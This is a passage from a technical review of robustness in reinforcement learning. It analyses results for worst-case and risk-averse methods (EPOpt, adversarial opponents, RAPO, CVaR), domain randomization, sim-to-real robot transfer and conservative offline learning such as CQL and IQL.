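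Packer and colleagues summarized their results as three success rates. "Default" means training and testing on the fixed version. "Interpolation" means training and testing on the random version. Plain training on the random version is domain randomization, so this score compares EPOpt with the proper control. "Extrapolation" is the geometric mean of three results. Two come from training on the fixed version and testing on the random or extreme version, which tests an unmodelled shift against a baseline trained in one environment. The third comes from training on the random version and testing on the extreme one, and it is the only result that compares EPOpt with domain randomization under extrapolation.

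The learning algorithms were A2C and PPO, each with and without EPOpt. Each combination ran with a feed-forward network, which acts on the current state alone, and with a recurrent network, which has a memory of the episode so far. These are the average success rates over the six tasks, in per cent:

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | feed-forward | 78.14 | 76.63 | 63.72 |
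| A2C | recurrent | 81.25 | 72.22 | 60.76 |
| PPO | feed-forward | 78.22 | 70.57 | 48.37 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.51 | 41.03 | 21.59 |
| A2C with EPOpt | feed-forward | 2.46 | 7.68 | 2.35 |
| A2C with EPOpt | recurrent | 9.91 | 20.89 | 5.42 |
| PPO with EPOpt | feed-forward | 85.40 | 85.15 | 59.26 |
| PPO with EPOpt | recurrent | 5.51 | 15.40 | 9.99 |

EPOpt helped in one of the four combinations, PPO with a feed-forward network. In the other three, it usually failed to learn the task, even in the fixed version. Plain A2C had the best extrapolation score. Packer and colleagues concluded that plain algorithms generalized better overall than specialized ones, which included EPOpt and RL², a method designed to adapt to each new environment.

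In the combination where EPOpt helped, the gains were confined to the tasks with continuous actions:

| Task | Actions | PPO, interpolation | With EPOpt | PPO, extrapolation | With EPOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | discrete | 72.78 | 69.20 | 64.93 | 65.05 |
| CartPole | discrete | 100.00 | 99.46 | 86.20 | 73.58 |
| MountainCar | discrete | 84.12 | 84.86 | 90.21 | 87.42 |
| Pendulum | continuous | 31.80 | 77.34 | 0.00 | 54.72 |
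| Half-cheetah | continuous | 95.02 | 99.28 | 38.51 | 53.41 |
| Hopper | continuous | 39.68 | 80.78 | 10.36 | 21.39 |

Pendulum accounts for most of the gain in extrapolation. Without it, the average is 58.0 for plain PPO and 60.2 with EPOpt, a difference of about 2 points instead of 11. The Pendulum result is also hard to attribute to pessimism about the environment. In the fixed version, where the physics never varied, plain PPO succeeded in no test episodes and PPO with EPOpt succeeded in all of them. Plain PPO's failure to learn the fixed task probably explains its extrapolation score as well, because a geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero.

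Something else in the EPOpt procedure must have made the fixed task learnable, perhaps the larger amount of data per update. EPOpt collected 100 complete episodes per round (20,000 time steps for Pendulum), while plain PPO collected trajectories of 128 to 512 steps. The hopper results are better evidence for pessimism. EPOpt did worse than plain PPO in the fixed version (58.62% against 85.54%) and much better in the random one, as one would expect if pessimism protects against bad environments. But larger batches would also help most where episodes differ most, and the hopper results varied widely over the five runs.

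The number of updates may also explain why EPOpt failed with A2C. Plain A2C learned from trajectories of 5 to 15 steps, whereas EPOpt collected 100 episodes per round, which left only 150 rounds in all of training. PPO is less affected by having few rounds because it reuses each batch for several updates.

Packer and colleagues had not invented any of the methods, and they tuned them all with the same kind of search. It covered 183 configurations for each training environment, and they repeated it five times. They picked the settings that did best in the version used for training, so the test conditions did not influence the choice. However, they fixed the settings specific to EPOpt in advance. It learned from every episode for the first 100 rounds and from only the worst 10% for the last 50. Two thirds of its training therefore used the average objective, and other schedules might have given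 better results.

Videos of the trained half-cheetahs also show that varied training can change an agent's gait without a pessimistic objective. Agents trained with plain A2C or PPO on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer strides. They moved more slowly but could recover after falling onto their faces. If an EPOpt agent had walked like this, an observer might well have attributed the gait to the pessimistic objective.

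### The cost of discarding good episodes

Learning only from bad episodes wastes data, and it can also discard the episodes in which the policy copes with a hard condition. Suppose one floor in ten is slippery, and the hopper falls on those floors unless it shortens its stride. Out of 100 episodes, about ten take place on slippery floors, and if the hopper falls in all of them, they make up the worst tenth. If the policy, which chooses its movements partly at random, happens to take short strides in one of them, the hopper stays upright. The return of that episode is then too high for the worst tenth, so the algorithm discards the only episode that shows how to cope with a slippery floor and learns from a mediocre episode on dry ground instead.

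Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem "blindness to success". It affects any method that estimates the CVaR objective from the worst episodes in a batch. The updates can discourage whatever led to a fall, but those episodes contain few examples of what to do instead. One of their tests used a maze where the short route passes a guard who may impose a large penalty. A longer route is safe, but agents trained with standard CVaR methods did not learn to reach the goal at all.

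Their remedy has two parts. The algorithm initially keeps all episodes and gradually reduces the fraction to the target, so that the policy can learn successful strategies before the objective becomes pessimistic. A sampling procedure also learns which conditions produce bad returns and generates them more often, with weights that correct for the change in frequency. If half of the hopper's episodes took place on slippery floors, nearly fifty episodes instead of ten would help estimate performance in the worst tenth. The method succeeded in the maze and improved risk aversion in driving and resource-allocation tasks. Because training and testing used the same distribution of conditions, these results concern interpolation. They show that a CVaR method may perform poorly because it failed to optimize the objective, so a poor result may be weak evidence about the objective itself.

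Xu, Ma and Li (2022), in *Quantification before Selection*, also criticise EPOpt for discarding data, and propose choosing environments before running them. Their method divides each physical range into bins and favours those that the agent has seldom visited or where it predicts its own returns badly. An untrained robot learns little from a task at which it always fails, so the hardest environments are not always the most useful. Xu and colleagues reported better robustness than several alternatives on four simulated robots. Their method selects informative examples without optimising for the worst case, which suggests that better examples could account for some of the gains of worst-case methods.

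### Training against an opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning in 2017. Instead of listing environments, the designer chooses where an opponent may push the robot, for instance at the feet, and how hard. The robot and the opponent take turns training, starting with the robot, and each is held fixed while the other trains. The robot is then tested without the opponent and under different physics.

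Pinto and colleagues found that robots trained against a worst-case opponent coped better with changes in mass and friction than robots trained without one. Neither property had varied in training, so this was an unmodelled shift. But the robots trained without an opponent had trained in only one environment, so the experiment could not show whether a worst-case opponent is better than randomly varied environments.

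Vinitsky and colleagues questioned whether a single opponent reliably helps even against that weaker baseline. They argued from game theory that such a contest may have no solution in which each side follows one fixed strategy, just as no single move is safe in rock-paper-scissors. In their side-wind example, the robot should train against an opponent that picks north or south at the start of each episode and then keeps the wind steady in that direction. The usual opponent network cannot do this because it adds random noise to its output at every step. With little noise the wind stays predictable, and with a lot of noise the gusts cancel out over time.

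To test for such overfitting, they trained the same kind of robot and opponent several times from different random starts, then swapped the opponents between runs. Robots did well against the opponent they had trained with and very badly against opponents from other runs, although those opponents had the same powers. A designer who looked only at returns during training would have missed this weakness.

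Their solution is to train the robot against a population of opponents. At the start of each episode, the program draws one opponent at random, and only that opponent learns from the episode. The robot maximizes its average return over the population, while each opponent tries to minimize that return. If the robot learns to lean against a north wind, an opponent that blows from the south becomes more effective. The objective doesn't reward opponents for being different, because different random starts were enough to make them differ. Robots trained against three opponents also performed well against opponents from other runs. The fix therefore works partly by restoring variety to a worst-case method.

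The opponents could add to the robot's motor commands, with up to a quarter of the robot's own strength. The held-out tests instead changed friction, setting it high for some parts of the body or the floor and low for the others. These are the average returns over eight such tests:

| Robot | No opponent | One opponent | Three opponents | Five opponents | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
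| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

These tests were an unmodelled shift for the robots that trained with opponents or with no disturbance. Domain randomization had an advantage because its robots had already trained with the same high and low frictions, though always applied to the whole body and floor at once. It scored highest on the hopper and the ant but did badly on the half-cheetah, where the training range was poorly chosen, as discussed earlier. Training against a population of opponents worked better than training in one environment on all three robots.

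The averages hide how much the two methods differed on individual hopper tests. On five of the eight tests, training against three opponents gave returns between 2080 and 2240, well above domain randomization at 1560 to 1650. On the other three, it gave about 600, hardly better than training with no opponent, while domain randomization stayed above 1650. The method that trains for the worst case therefore had the lower worst result, about 600 compared with 1560 for domain randomization, which trains for the average. Training against opponents had prepared the hopper for the worst disturbance of its motors, but this did not protect it from every change in friction.

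On the hopper, returns in the held-out tests rose with up to three opponents and then began to fall. The total amount of training was fixed, so each extra opponent left less data for the others, but Vinitsky and colleagues did not establish that this caused the decline. They tuned all the methods themselves, choosing the settings with the best average return on a separate set of altered masses and frictions. Even the robots that never trained on altered physics therefore had settings chosen using that kind of shift.

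### Reweighting simulated worlds

Kim and Sreenath published a more recent method, robust adversarial policy optimization (RAPO), in April 2026. It uses the link between risk aversion and KL limits described in the previous section, and has no opponent that pushes the robot. The robot acts in the standard simulator. For each recorded state and action, the program also computes the next state in several copies of the simulator with different physical properties. It then values the action by averaging over these next states, with more weight on the bad ones. A small network predicts how much extra weight to give them in each situation. After every update, the program also gives more weight to the copies in which the current policy does badly, again within a KL limit.

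The main tests used a simulated two-legged walker. Training varied mass, inertia, friction and motor strength from 0.8 to 1.2 times their standard values, and the tests varied one property at a time from 0.5 to 1.5 times. RAPO did about as well as plain PPO within the training range, but outside it RAPO's returns stayed high while plain PPO's collapsed. Domain randomization slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, training against a single opponent was unstable, and EPOpt was conservative. On the hopper, half-cheetah and ant, RAPO also outperformed domain randomization, which in turn outperformed plain PPO.

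The quadrotor experiment discussed earlier was a larger extrapolation. The test doubled the maximum load to 0.5 kg, the maximum cable length to 1 m, and the strength of the random disturbances. Within the training range, the average tracking errors were close together: 7.5 cm for plain PPO, 7.6 cm for RAPO, 7.8 cm for domain randomization, 8.4 cm with a learned opponent and 9.1 cm for EPOpt. In the harder test, RAPO's error rose only to 9.4 cm, against 14.6 cm for domain randomization. The two older pessimistic methods, the learned opponent and EPOpt, had higher crash rates in that test and were also somewhat less accurate within the training range, where RAPO nearly matched plain PPO.

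Kim and Sreenath also tested their method with parts switched off. With both kinds of reweighting off, it becomes PPO on a uniform mixture of the simulator copies, which amounts to domain randomization with the same code and training budget. This version lost the most performance outside the training range on all four robots. Switching off only one kind of reweighting did less damage. This suggests that pessimism can make agents more robust than varied training alone. The evidence is stronger than a comparison of separate algorithms because these versions differ only in weighting, but it applies to extrapolation along properties that training had already varied.

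These results call for some caution because the team that developed RAPO also ran all the baselines. The team matched the amount of simulated experience and the size of the networks, but RAPO does more computation per update. Variety also mattered within RAPO. Increasing the number of simulator copies from 4 to 16 raised a normalized score from 0.65 to 0.73 on the walker and from 0.50 to 0.62 on the ant, while increasing it to 32 made little further difference.

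### How wide the control should be

The best range for domain randomization depends on the task and the algorithm, as mentioned earlier. The study behind that finding, *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, appeared in July 2026 and covered 18 simulated control tasks. It tested no pessimistic method. It compared PPO with SAC, which learns from a store of past experience, and TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model of the environment. Each trained without randomization and at four widths. Mass, for instance, varied as follows, with damping, motor strength, friction and the length of the limbs varying in similar steps:

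| Training | Mass, relative to standard | Test with mass at 0.70–0.85 or 1.15–1.30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | unmodelled shift |
| Narrow | 0.85–1.15 | extrapolation |
| Moderate | 0.80–1.20 | partly extrapolation |
| Broad | 0.70–1.30 | interpolation |
| Extensive | 0.50–1.80 | interpolation |

Broad and extensive training did not consistently beat narrow or moderate training in this test, though they should have if coverage were all that mattered. On a task in which a robotic finger spins an object, narrow training did well with all three algorithms, although every test condition lay outside its range. In a second test, with conditions close to standard, narrow training often improved on training in a single environment, and widening the range further could undo part of the gain.

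A wider randomization range makes learning harder and leaves less experience of each kind of environment. Each score in these results comes from the best of several training runs, which hides how often a setting fails. Even so, a pessimistic method that beats domain randomization at one width might lose to it at another, and none of the comparisons above searched systematically for the best width on every task.

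Benchmarks have started to cover more than physics. Robust Gymnasium, which Gu, Shi and colleagues released in 2025, has more than sixty tasks and can disturb the agent's observations, actions and rewards, as well as the environment itself. They tested standard algorithms and ones designed for robustness, and found significant weaknesses in every kind. An algorithm designed to withstand one kind of disturbance is not guaranteed to withstand the others, as the hopper's uneven results under altered friction also suggest.

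### The worst case in a simpler setting

In a physics simulator, changing the objective also changes which episodes the agent learns from and how stable its training is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) avoids these complications by using problems that resemble slot machines. Infra-Bayesianism is a decision theory in which an agent averages over possibilities when it has reasonable probabilities for them and assumes the worst when it has none.

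In the main experiment, the agent chooses between two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a loss of 1000. The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which arm is which but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky. The baseline is a Bayesian agent that starts with a probability that the world is risky, updates it from experience and maximizes expected reward. Regret here is relative to the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

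| Risky worlds | Agent | Initial probability of risk | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 99% | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian | 1% | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 0.0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the two agents did equally well when the Bayesian agent had the right initial probability. Pessimism helped only when that probability was badly wrong. In mostly safe worlds, pessimism led to high regret. The regrets imply that each run lasted 100 pulls and that each pull of the worse arm added 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled the worse arm 99 times out of 100.

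Aryal and colleagues chose the Bayesian agent's initial probabilities, and giving the risky world only 1% made it hard for that agent to be cautious. The regrets imply a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trapped arm, which makes that arm worse than the other by an average of 9.6 per pull. In a safe world, the better-paying arm gains 0.4 per pull. Once an agent knows which arm that is, it should expect to gain from pulling it only if it puts the chance of a risky world below 4%, since 0.4 × 0.96 = 9.6 × 0.04. An initial probability of 10% would probably have been enough to make the Bayesian agent cautious. The choice of prior also matters in a second experiment, in which the agent knew only that one arm paid off with probability 0.3 to 0.7 and the other with probability 0.4 to 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent chose the second arm, and Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian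 agent with a uniform prior would have done the same.

Both agents' hypotheses also included the trap, so the experiment tested a wrong estimate of a known risk, not an unmodelled shift. If the trap had been on the lower-reward arm, which no hypothesis allowed for, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution would have led it to choose that arm. The chance of at least one catastrophe over 99 pulls would have been about 63%.

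## Transfer from simulation to physical robots

In the simulator experiments, researchers chose every shift, such as lower friction or a heavier load. A physical robot differs from its simulator in friction, motor delay, sensor error and wear all at once and by unknown amounts, so a single test can mix interpolation, extrapolation and unmodelled shift. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) sent the same target positions to a robot arm and to its simulated copy. The two moved quite differently, and the mismatch varied from joint to joint.

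Hardware also changes over time. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) re-ran an old OpenAI policy that turns a block in a robot hand to one requested orientation after another. The policy had originally reached an average of 18.8 orientations in a row, but it reached only 4.0 in the new test, probably because the team had since modified the hand and its surroundings. A difference between a new method's score and an old published one can therefore come from changes in the hardware as much as from the method.

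### What averaging over varied simulations achieved

Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm entirely in simulation to push a puck to a target on a table. They used ordinary domain randomization, varying 95 properties, including the mass of each part of the arm, the puck's friction, the delay between actions and the noise in the sensors. The simulated tests below used random dynamics, and the real tests used the unmodified physical arm.

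| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Randomized, sees the last eight states and actions | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomized, sees only the current state | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Not randomized, sees only the current state | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly mattered, since it raised success from 0 of 10 trials to 8 of 12 for the same kind of network. The further gain from memory, to 25 of 28, is less certain because it could be due to chance.

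There is still good reason to expect memory to help. A policy without memory has to push the puck in a way that works tolerably on every table, while a policy with memory can use the puck's first movements to work out how slippery the table is and push accordingly. It therefore only has to be cautious when the table requires it. In Iyengar's theory, too, the best policy against a fixed but unknown environment depends on what has happened so far. When Peng and colleagues attached a packet of chips to the bottom of the puck, which reduced its friction, the policy with memory still succeeded in 91% of trials. But in simulations by Packer and colleagues, networks with memory usually generalized worse than networks without it.

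Peng and colleagues also trained policies with memory, each with one source of variation removed. Success on the real arm fell to 64% with fixed masses for the arm's parts, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise. Delay and sensor noise thus seem to have mattered more than mass and friction, the properties that simulator studies of pessimism most often change. A worst-case objective over masses and frictions would not have protected the arm against delay or sensor noise.

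Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of ranges. Their training started in one simulated environment matched to measurements of the real hand. The program then repeatedly set one property to the edge of its current range, drew the others at random and recorded how well the policy did. The range widened if the average result at that edge was good enough and narrowed if it was poor. The edge tests also supplied training data, so extreme conditions came up more often than under uniform sampling, but the program did not select them for their low returns. The team also used random networks to generate disturbances that stood in for physical effects missing from the simulator. Nobody trained those networks to make the hand fail, so the result is not evidence for training against an opponent.

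The hand solved a Rubik's cube, but the simpler block task provided the more informative comparison. Two policies had the same training time and settings, but one used manually chosen ranges and the other used automatically chosen ones. The policy with manual ranges averaged 42.5 orientations in a row in simulation, out of a maximum of 50, but only 2.7 over ten trials on the real hand. The one with automatic ranges averaged 40.5 in simulation and 13.3 over ten real trials, a difference that the simulated scores did not predict. A policy with still wider ranges and much more training averaged 32.0 on the real hand, though the extra training may account for part of the gain.

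The same problem is more severe in sensing. A vision network trained without randomized images misjudged the cube's orientation by an average of 4° in simulation and 129° on real images, which is no better than random guessing. With randomized images, the average error was 7° in simulation and 8° on real images.

Wider randomization ranges are not always better, as the July 2026 simulator study also found. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, had a real arm push a box whose centre of mass was off-centre by an unknown amount. In 30 attempts per method, policies trained in a single environment succeeded 13% of the time, and policies trained on a fixed, wide range never succeeded, because that range had made the task too hard to learn even in simulation. The automatic method from the Rubik's cube project reached 27%, and the team's own method,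 which widens the ranges only while the policy still succeeds about half the time, reached 60%. None of these methods is pessimistic, so the differences come from how each one set its ranges.

The box experiment also illustrates adaptation. The policy's input includes its recent observations and actions. In one recorded attempt, the gripper first touched the box lightly, which revealed where the weight lay, and then moved across to push from a better position.

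### Risk-averse walking robots

Most hardware work with an explicitly risk-averse objective uses four-legged robots and distributional reinforcement learning. This method estimates the full distribution of returns that could follow from each situation, rather than only the average as ordinary algorithms do, so training can give extra weight to the low end. This is pessimism about random outcomes, although the distribution also reflects any variation in the simulated robot that the policy cannot observe.

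Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy with an adjustable risk setting. The worse half of the predicted returns gets 93% of the weight at the most risk-averse setting used in training, and 7% at the most risk-seeking. One network learned all the settings on the same simulated terrain, so they differ in little besides the objective.

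The team then commanded a real ANYmal robot to walk up two steps at 1.2 metres per second. The reported percentages imply eight tries per setting on the low step and seven on the high one:

| Risk setting | 27 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded | 41 cm step: refused, failed, succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Averse | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
| Seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

The robot never managed to climb the high step, and the risk-averse setting usually kept it standing in front of the step instead of trying and failing. This useful behaviour transferred from simulation. On the low step, the risk-seeking setting did best, with more successes and slightly fewer failures than the risk-averse one. Risk aversion made the robot attempt fewer climbs, but there is no sign that it made the robot climb better. The robot also had a map of the terrain ahead, so it may have stopped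 because it detected a danger, not because the terrain was unfamiliar.

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports far larger gains, but its figures come from simulation. The method trains a policy to maximize CVaR over the worst half of returns. When the simulated robot stepped down from a 40 cm platform, it landed successfully 93% of the time, compared with 14% for plain PPO, 21% for PPO with wider randomization and 44% for a method that estimates the properties of its surroundings. At 45 cm the risk-averse policy's success rate fell to 31%, which was still the highest. Unlike the others, the risk-averse method also learned a distribution of returns, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective. For the real robot, an Aliengo, the paper provides photographs and videos of recoveries from pushes and missed steps,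 but no trial counts or success rates.

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, October 2025) reports a more informative hardware test. It compares policies for a Unitree Go2 that were trained with the same simulator, reward and randomization but different objectives. Plain PPO maximized the average return. The risk-averse policies also maximized it, but had to keep their CVaR above a threshold that rose as they improved. Training used flat ground and varied only the joint controllers and sensor noise. The robot was then tested on a real ramp and on a strip of turf with soft 11 cm cones hidden under it, neither of which was modelled in training. Success on the turf meant staying upright and following commands for 80 seconds.

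| Objective | Flat ground: success, time | Ramp: success, time | Turf: success, reward per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 100%, 12.0 s | 30%, 7.4 s | 55%, 1.09 |
| CVaR over the worst 25% | 100%, 15.0 s | 70%, 12.5 s | 60%, 1.14 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 100%, 18.0 s | 55%, 19.0 s | 85%, 1.01 |

Here risk aversion improved success under shifts absent from training, compared with a control that had the same randomization. But it also reduced speed. On flat ground, where no policy was less safe than the others, the most risk-averse one took 50% longer than plain PPO. More pessimism did not always help, either. On the ramp, the most risk-averse policy took short steps and sometimes failed to climb at all.

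Zeng and Dixit state that they ran 15 trials per policy and setting, but success rates such as 55%, 70% and 85% are impossible with 15 trials, though possible with 20. Even with 20, the gap between 55% and 85% on the turf might be due to chance, but the gap between 30% and 70% on the ramp probably isn't. The simulator's predictions for slopes were also wrong. Plain PPO did best on a 20-degree incline in simulation but had the lowest success rate on the real ramp.

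The experiment does not compare against a plain PPO policy trained on simulated slopes and rough ground, which would be a natural baseline. The results therefore support pessimism when the training simulation lacks the relevant variety, but they do not show that pessimism works better than adding that variety.

Zeng and Dixit also tested a program that switched between the three policies and increasingly favoured whichever had earned the most reward. Within about two minutes it settled on plain PPO on flat ground and the moderately averse policy on the ramp, so the robot did not have to use the same level of caution everywhere. On the turf, however, the program ruled out the most averse policy because it earned the least reward, even though the robot stayed upright most often with it. Choosing policies by trial also requires a robot that can withstand a few bad choices.

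### Fewer crashes while learning

In *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024), a tenth-scale car learned to drive fast off-road by practising on the real course, without transfer from a simulator. The paper uses pessimism to make that practice safer. Its results therefore measure safety during learning and provide little evidence about how a finished policy performs in new conditions.

The method trains several networks to predict the distribution of returns, pools their predictions and maximizes the CVaR of the pool. If only one network predicts a possible rollover, the pooled average barely changes, but the average of the worst tenth drops sharply. The networks often disagree this way about actions the car has rarely tried, so the objective penalizes unfamiliar actions as well as risky ones. A separate speed limit starts low and rises only as the predictions for faster driving improve.

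On the real course, the car crashed twice during training, neither time above 2 metres per second. With a standard algorithm, it crashed four times, twice above that speed. The car's final speed was 3.32 metres per second, 14% higher than the 2.92 reached with the standard algorithm. The paper's introduction describes the fall in failures as more than half, but total crashes fell by exactly half, and the counts are too small to support strong conclusions by themselves.

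The simulated version, with five training runs per method, gives firmer support. On flat ground, rollovers fell from 287 to 69 and speed rose from 5.87 to 6.81 metres per second. Removing the part that handles disagreement raised rollovers to 122, and removing the speed limit raised them to 108, so both contributed. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that a network with fewer crashes to fit can estimate ordinary driving more accurately. But very strong risk aversion made the simulated car much slower.

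### Small samples and tuned ranges

Trials on real robots are slow and can break the machine, so even careful studies run few of them. Fourteen successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 46% to 88%. Repeating trials with one trained policy also does not measure the variation between training runs, which can be large. Schneider and colleagues tested a single policy on the real ANYmal, so a policy from a second training run might have behaved differently on the low step.

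Selection bias probably makes transfer look more successful than it is. A team whose robot keeps falling has less reason to publish, and a video of a good recovery doesn't show how many falls came before it. This bias affects randomization and pessimism alike, so the reported success rates are more doubtful than comparisons within a single study.

Designers may also have fitted the training to the robot they later tested. Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues observe in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies* (2019) that most successes with domain randomization used real-world data to choose the ranges. Akkaya and colleagues say that their earlier block-turning result took months of manual tuning, with repeated checks on the robot. When they trained a new policy for the modified hand with the same ranges, it averaged only 2.7 orientations in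 a row. If a designer adjusts the ranges until the robot works, the training distribution already reflects that robot, and the final test is closer to interpolation than it appears.

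## Agents trained from fixed datasets

In offline reinforcement learning, developers cannot test a policy, adjust its training and test it again, as robotics teams can. Most offline methods are conservative, meaning that they steer the agent away from actions the data do not cover. They do this to handle gaps in the data, not changes in the environment, so any benefit in new environments would be a side effect.

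### How missing actions inflate the estimates

Many offline methods learn a Q-function, written Q(s, a), which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and choosing well from then on. Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Training moves Q(s, a) towards a target:

*target = r + γ × the maximum over a′ of Q(s′, a′).*

The maximum ranges over every possible action in s′, including actions that never appear there in the data. The network can only estimate the values of those actions by extrapolating from others. Suppose that in one state the recorded hopper always took a stride, worth 10, and the network estimates that a leap is worth 12. A leap is actually worth only 2, because the hopper would fall, but the maximum uses the estimate of 12. The error then spreads backwards, because every step that leads to this state gets an inflated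 target, and the policy learns to seek out the state and leap. An agent that could act would try the leap, fall and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't test the leap.

### Two repairs

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, adds a penalty to the training loss. In its most common form, training minimizes the following quantity, averaged over the dataset:

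*w × [ ln(the sum over all a of exp Q(s, a)) − Q(s, recorded action) ] + ½ × (Q(s, recorded action) − target)².*

The weight w sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the penalty lowers the highest estimates, while raising those of recorded actions. The squared error keeps the estimates of recorded actions near their targets, but no term stops the estimates of actions missing from the data from falling.

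In the hopper example with w = 1, the downward push on the leap's estimate equals the leap's share of the sum of exponentials minus its share of the data. The first share is e¹² / (e¹⁰ + e¹²), or 88%, and the second is zero, so training lowers the estimate quickly. By the time the estimate has fallen to 7, the policy favors the stride, and the push has almost disappeared because the leap's share of the sum is only 5%.

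Suppose instead that 10% of the recorded actions in this state were leaps, with an average target of 12. Fitting those targets now limits how far the penalty lowers the leap's estimate. With fixed targets, the estimates settle at about 9.6 for the leap and 10.3 for the stride, so the policy still prefers the stride. If half the recorded actions were leaps, the estimates would settle at about 11.5 and 10.5, and the policy would leap. The calculation is the same whether the 12 is an error or the leap's true value, so the penalty can also make the agent reject a good action that is rare in the data.

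Kumar and colleagues proved that a strong enough penalty keeps the estimated value of the policy from exceeding its true value in the recorded states. They also showed that a version of the method is equivalent to maximizing return minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour, with return measured in a model built from the data. CQL therefore also pushes the policy towards that behaviour, which may help whether or not the value estimates are accurate. The "survival instinct" experiments, discussed later, examine this possibility.

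*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains without evaluating actions missing from the dataset. IQL replaces the maximum in the target with V(s′), an estimate of how good the better recorded actions are in the next state, s′. Training fits V by minimizing an asymmetric squared error, which gives weight τ to actions worth more than V and 1 − τ to actions worth less. If two equally common actions are worth 10 and 4, then τ = 0.5 gives their average, 7, while τ = 0.9 gives 9.4. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action. The policy then learns to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those whose Q-value exceeds V.

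The scores below, from Kumar and colleagues, show how much CQL's penalty matters. They come from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, and are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. CQL is built on SAC, so the first column, SAC, is close to CQL without the penalty. Behavioural cloning learns to copy the recorded actions and estimates no values.

| Dataset | SAC | CQL | Behavioural cloning |
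|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random policy | 30.5 | 35.4 | 2.1 |
| Half-cheetah, medium policy | −4.3 | 44.4 | 36.1 |
| Hopper, random policy | 11.3 | 10.8 | 9.8 |
| Hopper, medium policy | 0.8 | 58.0 | 29.0 |
| Hopper, expert policy | 0.7 | 109.9 | 109.0 |
| Hopper, random and expert mixed | 5.6 | 110.5 | 10.1 |

Without the penalty, SAC learned almost nothing from expert data. It did about as well as CQL on the hopper data from a random policy, probably because random behaviour tries most actions. The SAC scores came from an earlier paper, and CQL used a lower learning rate for its policy, but these differences are far too small to explain a gap of more than 100 points. In all these tests, the agent acted in the environment that had produced its data.

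### Unfamiliar states in a familiar environment

Even if the environment does not change, an offline agent can reach states that are missing from the dataset. A hopper whose strides differ slightly from the recorded ones will soon lean at angles the dataset does not contain. CQL's penalty applies only to actions in recorded states, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the policy may still encounter unfamiliar states when deployed.

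Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that offline agents often fail in the states they reach by acting. They trained IQL agents on six D4RL tasks and then let them continue learning by acting. Throughout, they compared each agent's actions with an expert policy's in the training states, in other states from the same dataset, and in the states the agent itself reached. In many of the tasks, the extra training reduced the error in the states the agent reached, while the other two errors stayed flat. The error in the agent's own states was also the best predictor of its performance. The agents had apparently learned about as much as they could in recorded states, so handling untried actions better there would have helped them little.

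Adding noise to the expert's actions during data collection widened the data's coverage. This generally improved performance even though the recorded actions were worse, which suggests that variety can matter more than quality. Shifting each action at test time in the direction that raised its estimated value also improved performance on many tasks. However, this second remedy makes the agent rely more on its value estimates in unfamiliar states, while pessimistic training is meant to make it rely on them less.

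Park and colleagues also found that poor results can come from how a method turns its value estimates into a policy. On a simulated walker, using the same IQL value function, IQL's usual weighted copying scored 99, while a policy trained to maximize the estimated value and stay close to the data scored 191. The second approach matched or beat weighted copying in 15 of 16 settings. A conservative agent can therefore fail for reasons other than too much or too little pessimism.

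### New game levels and new instructions

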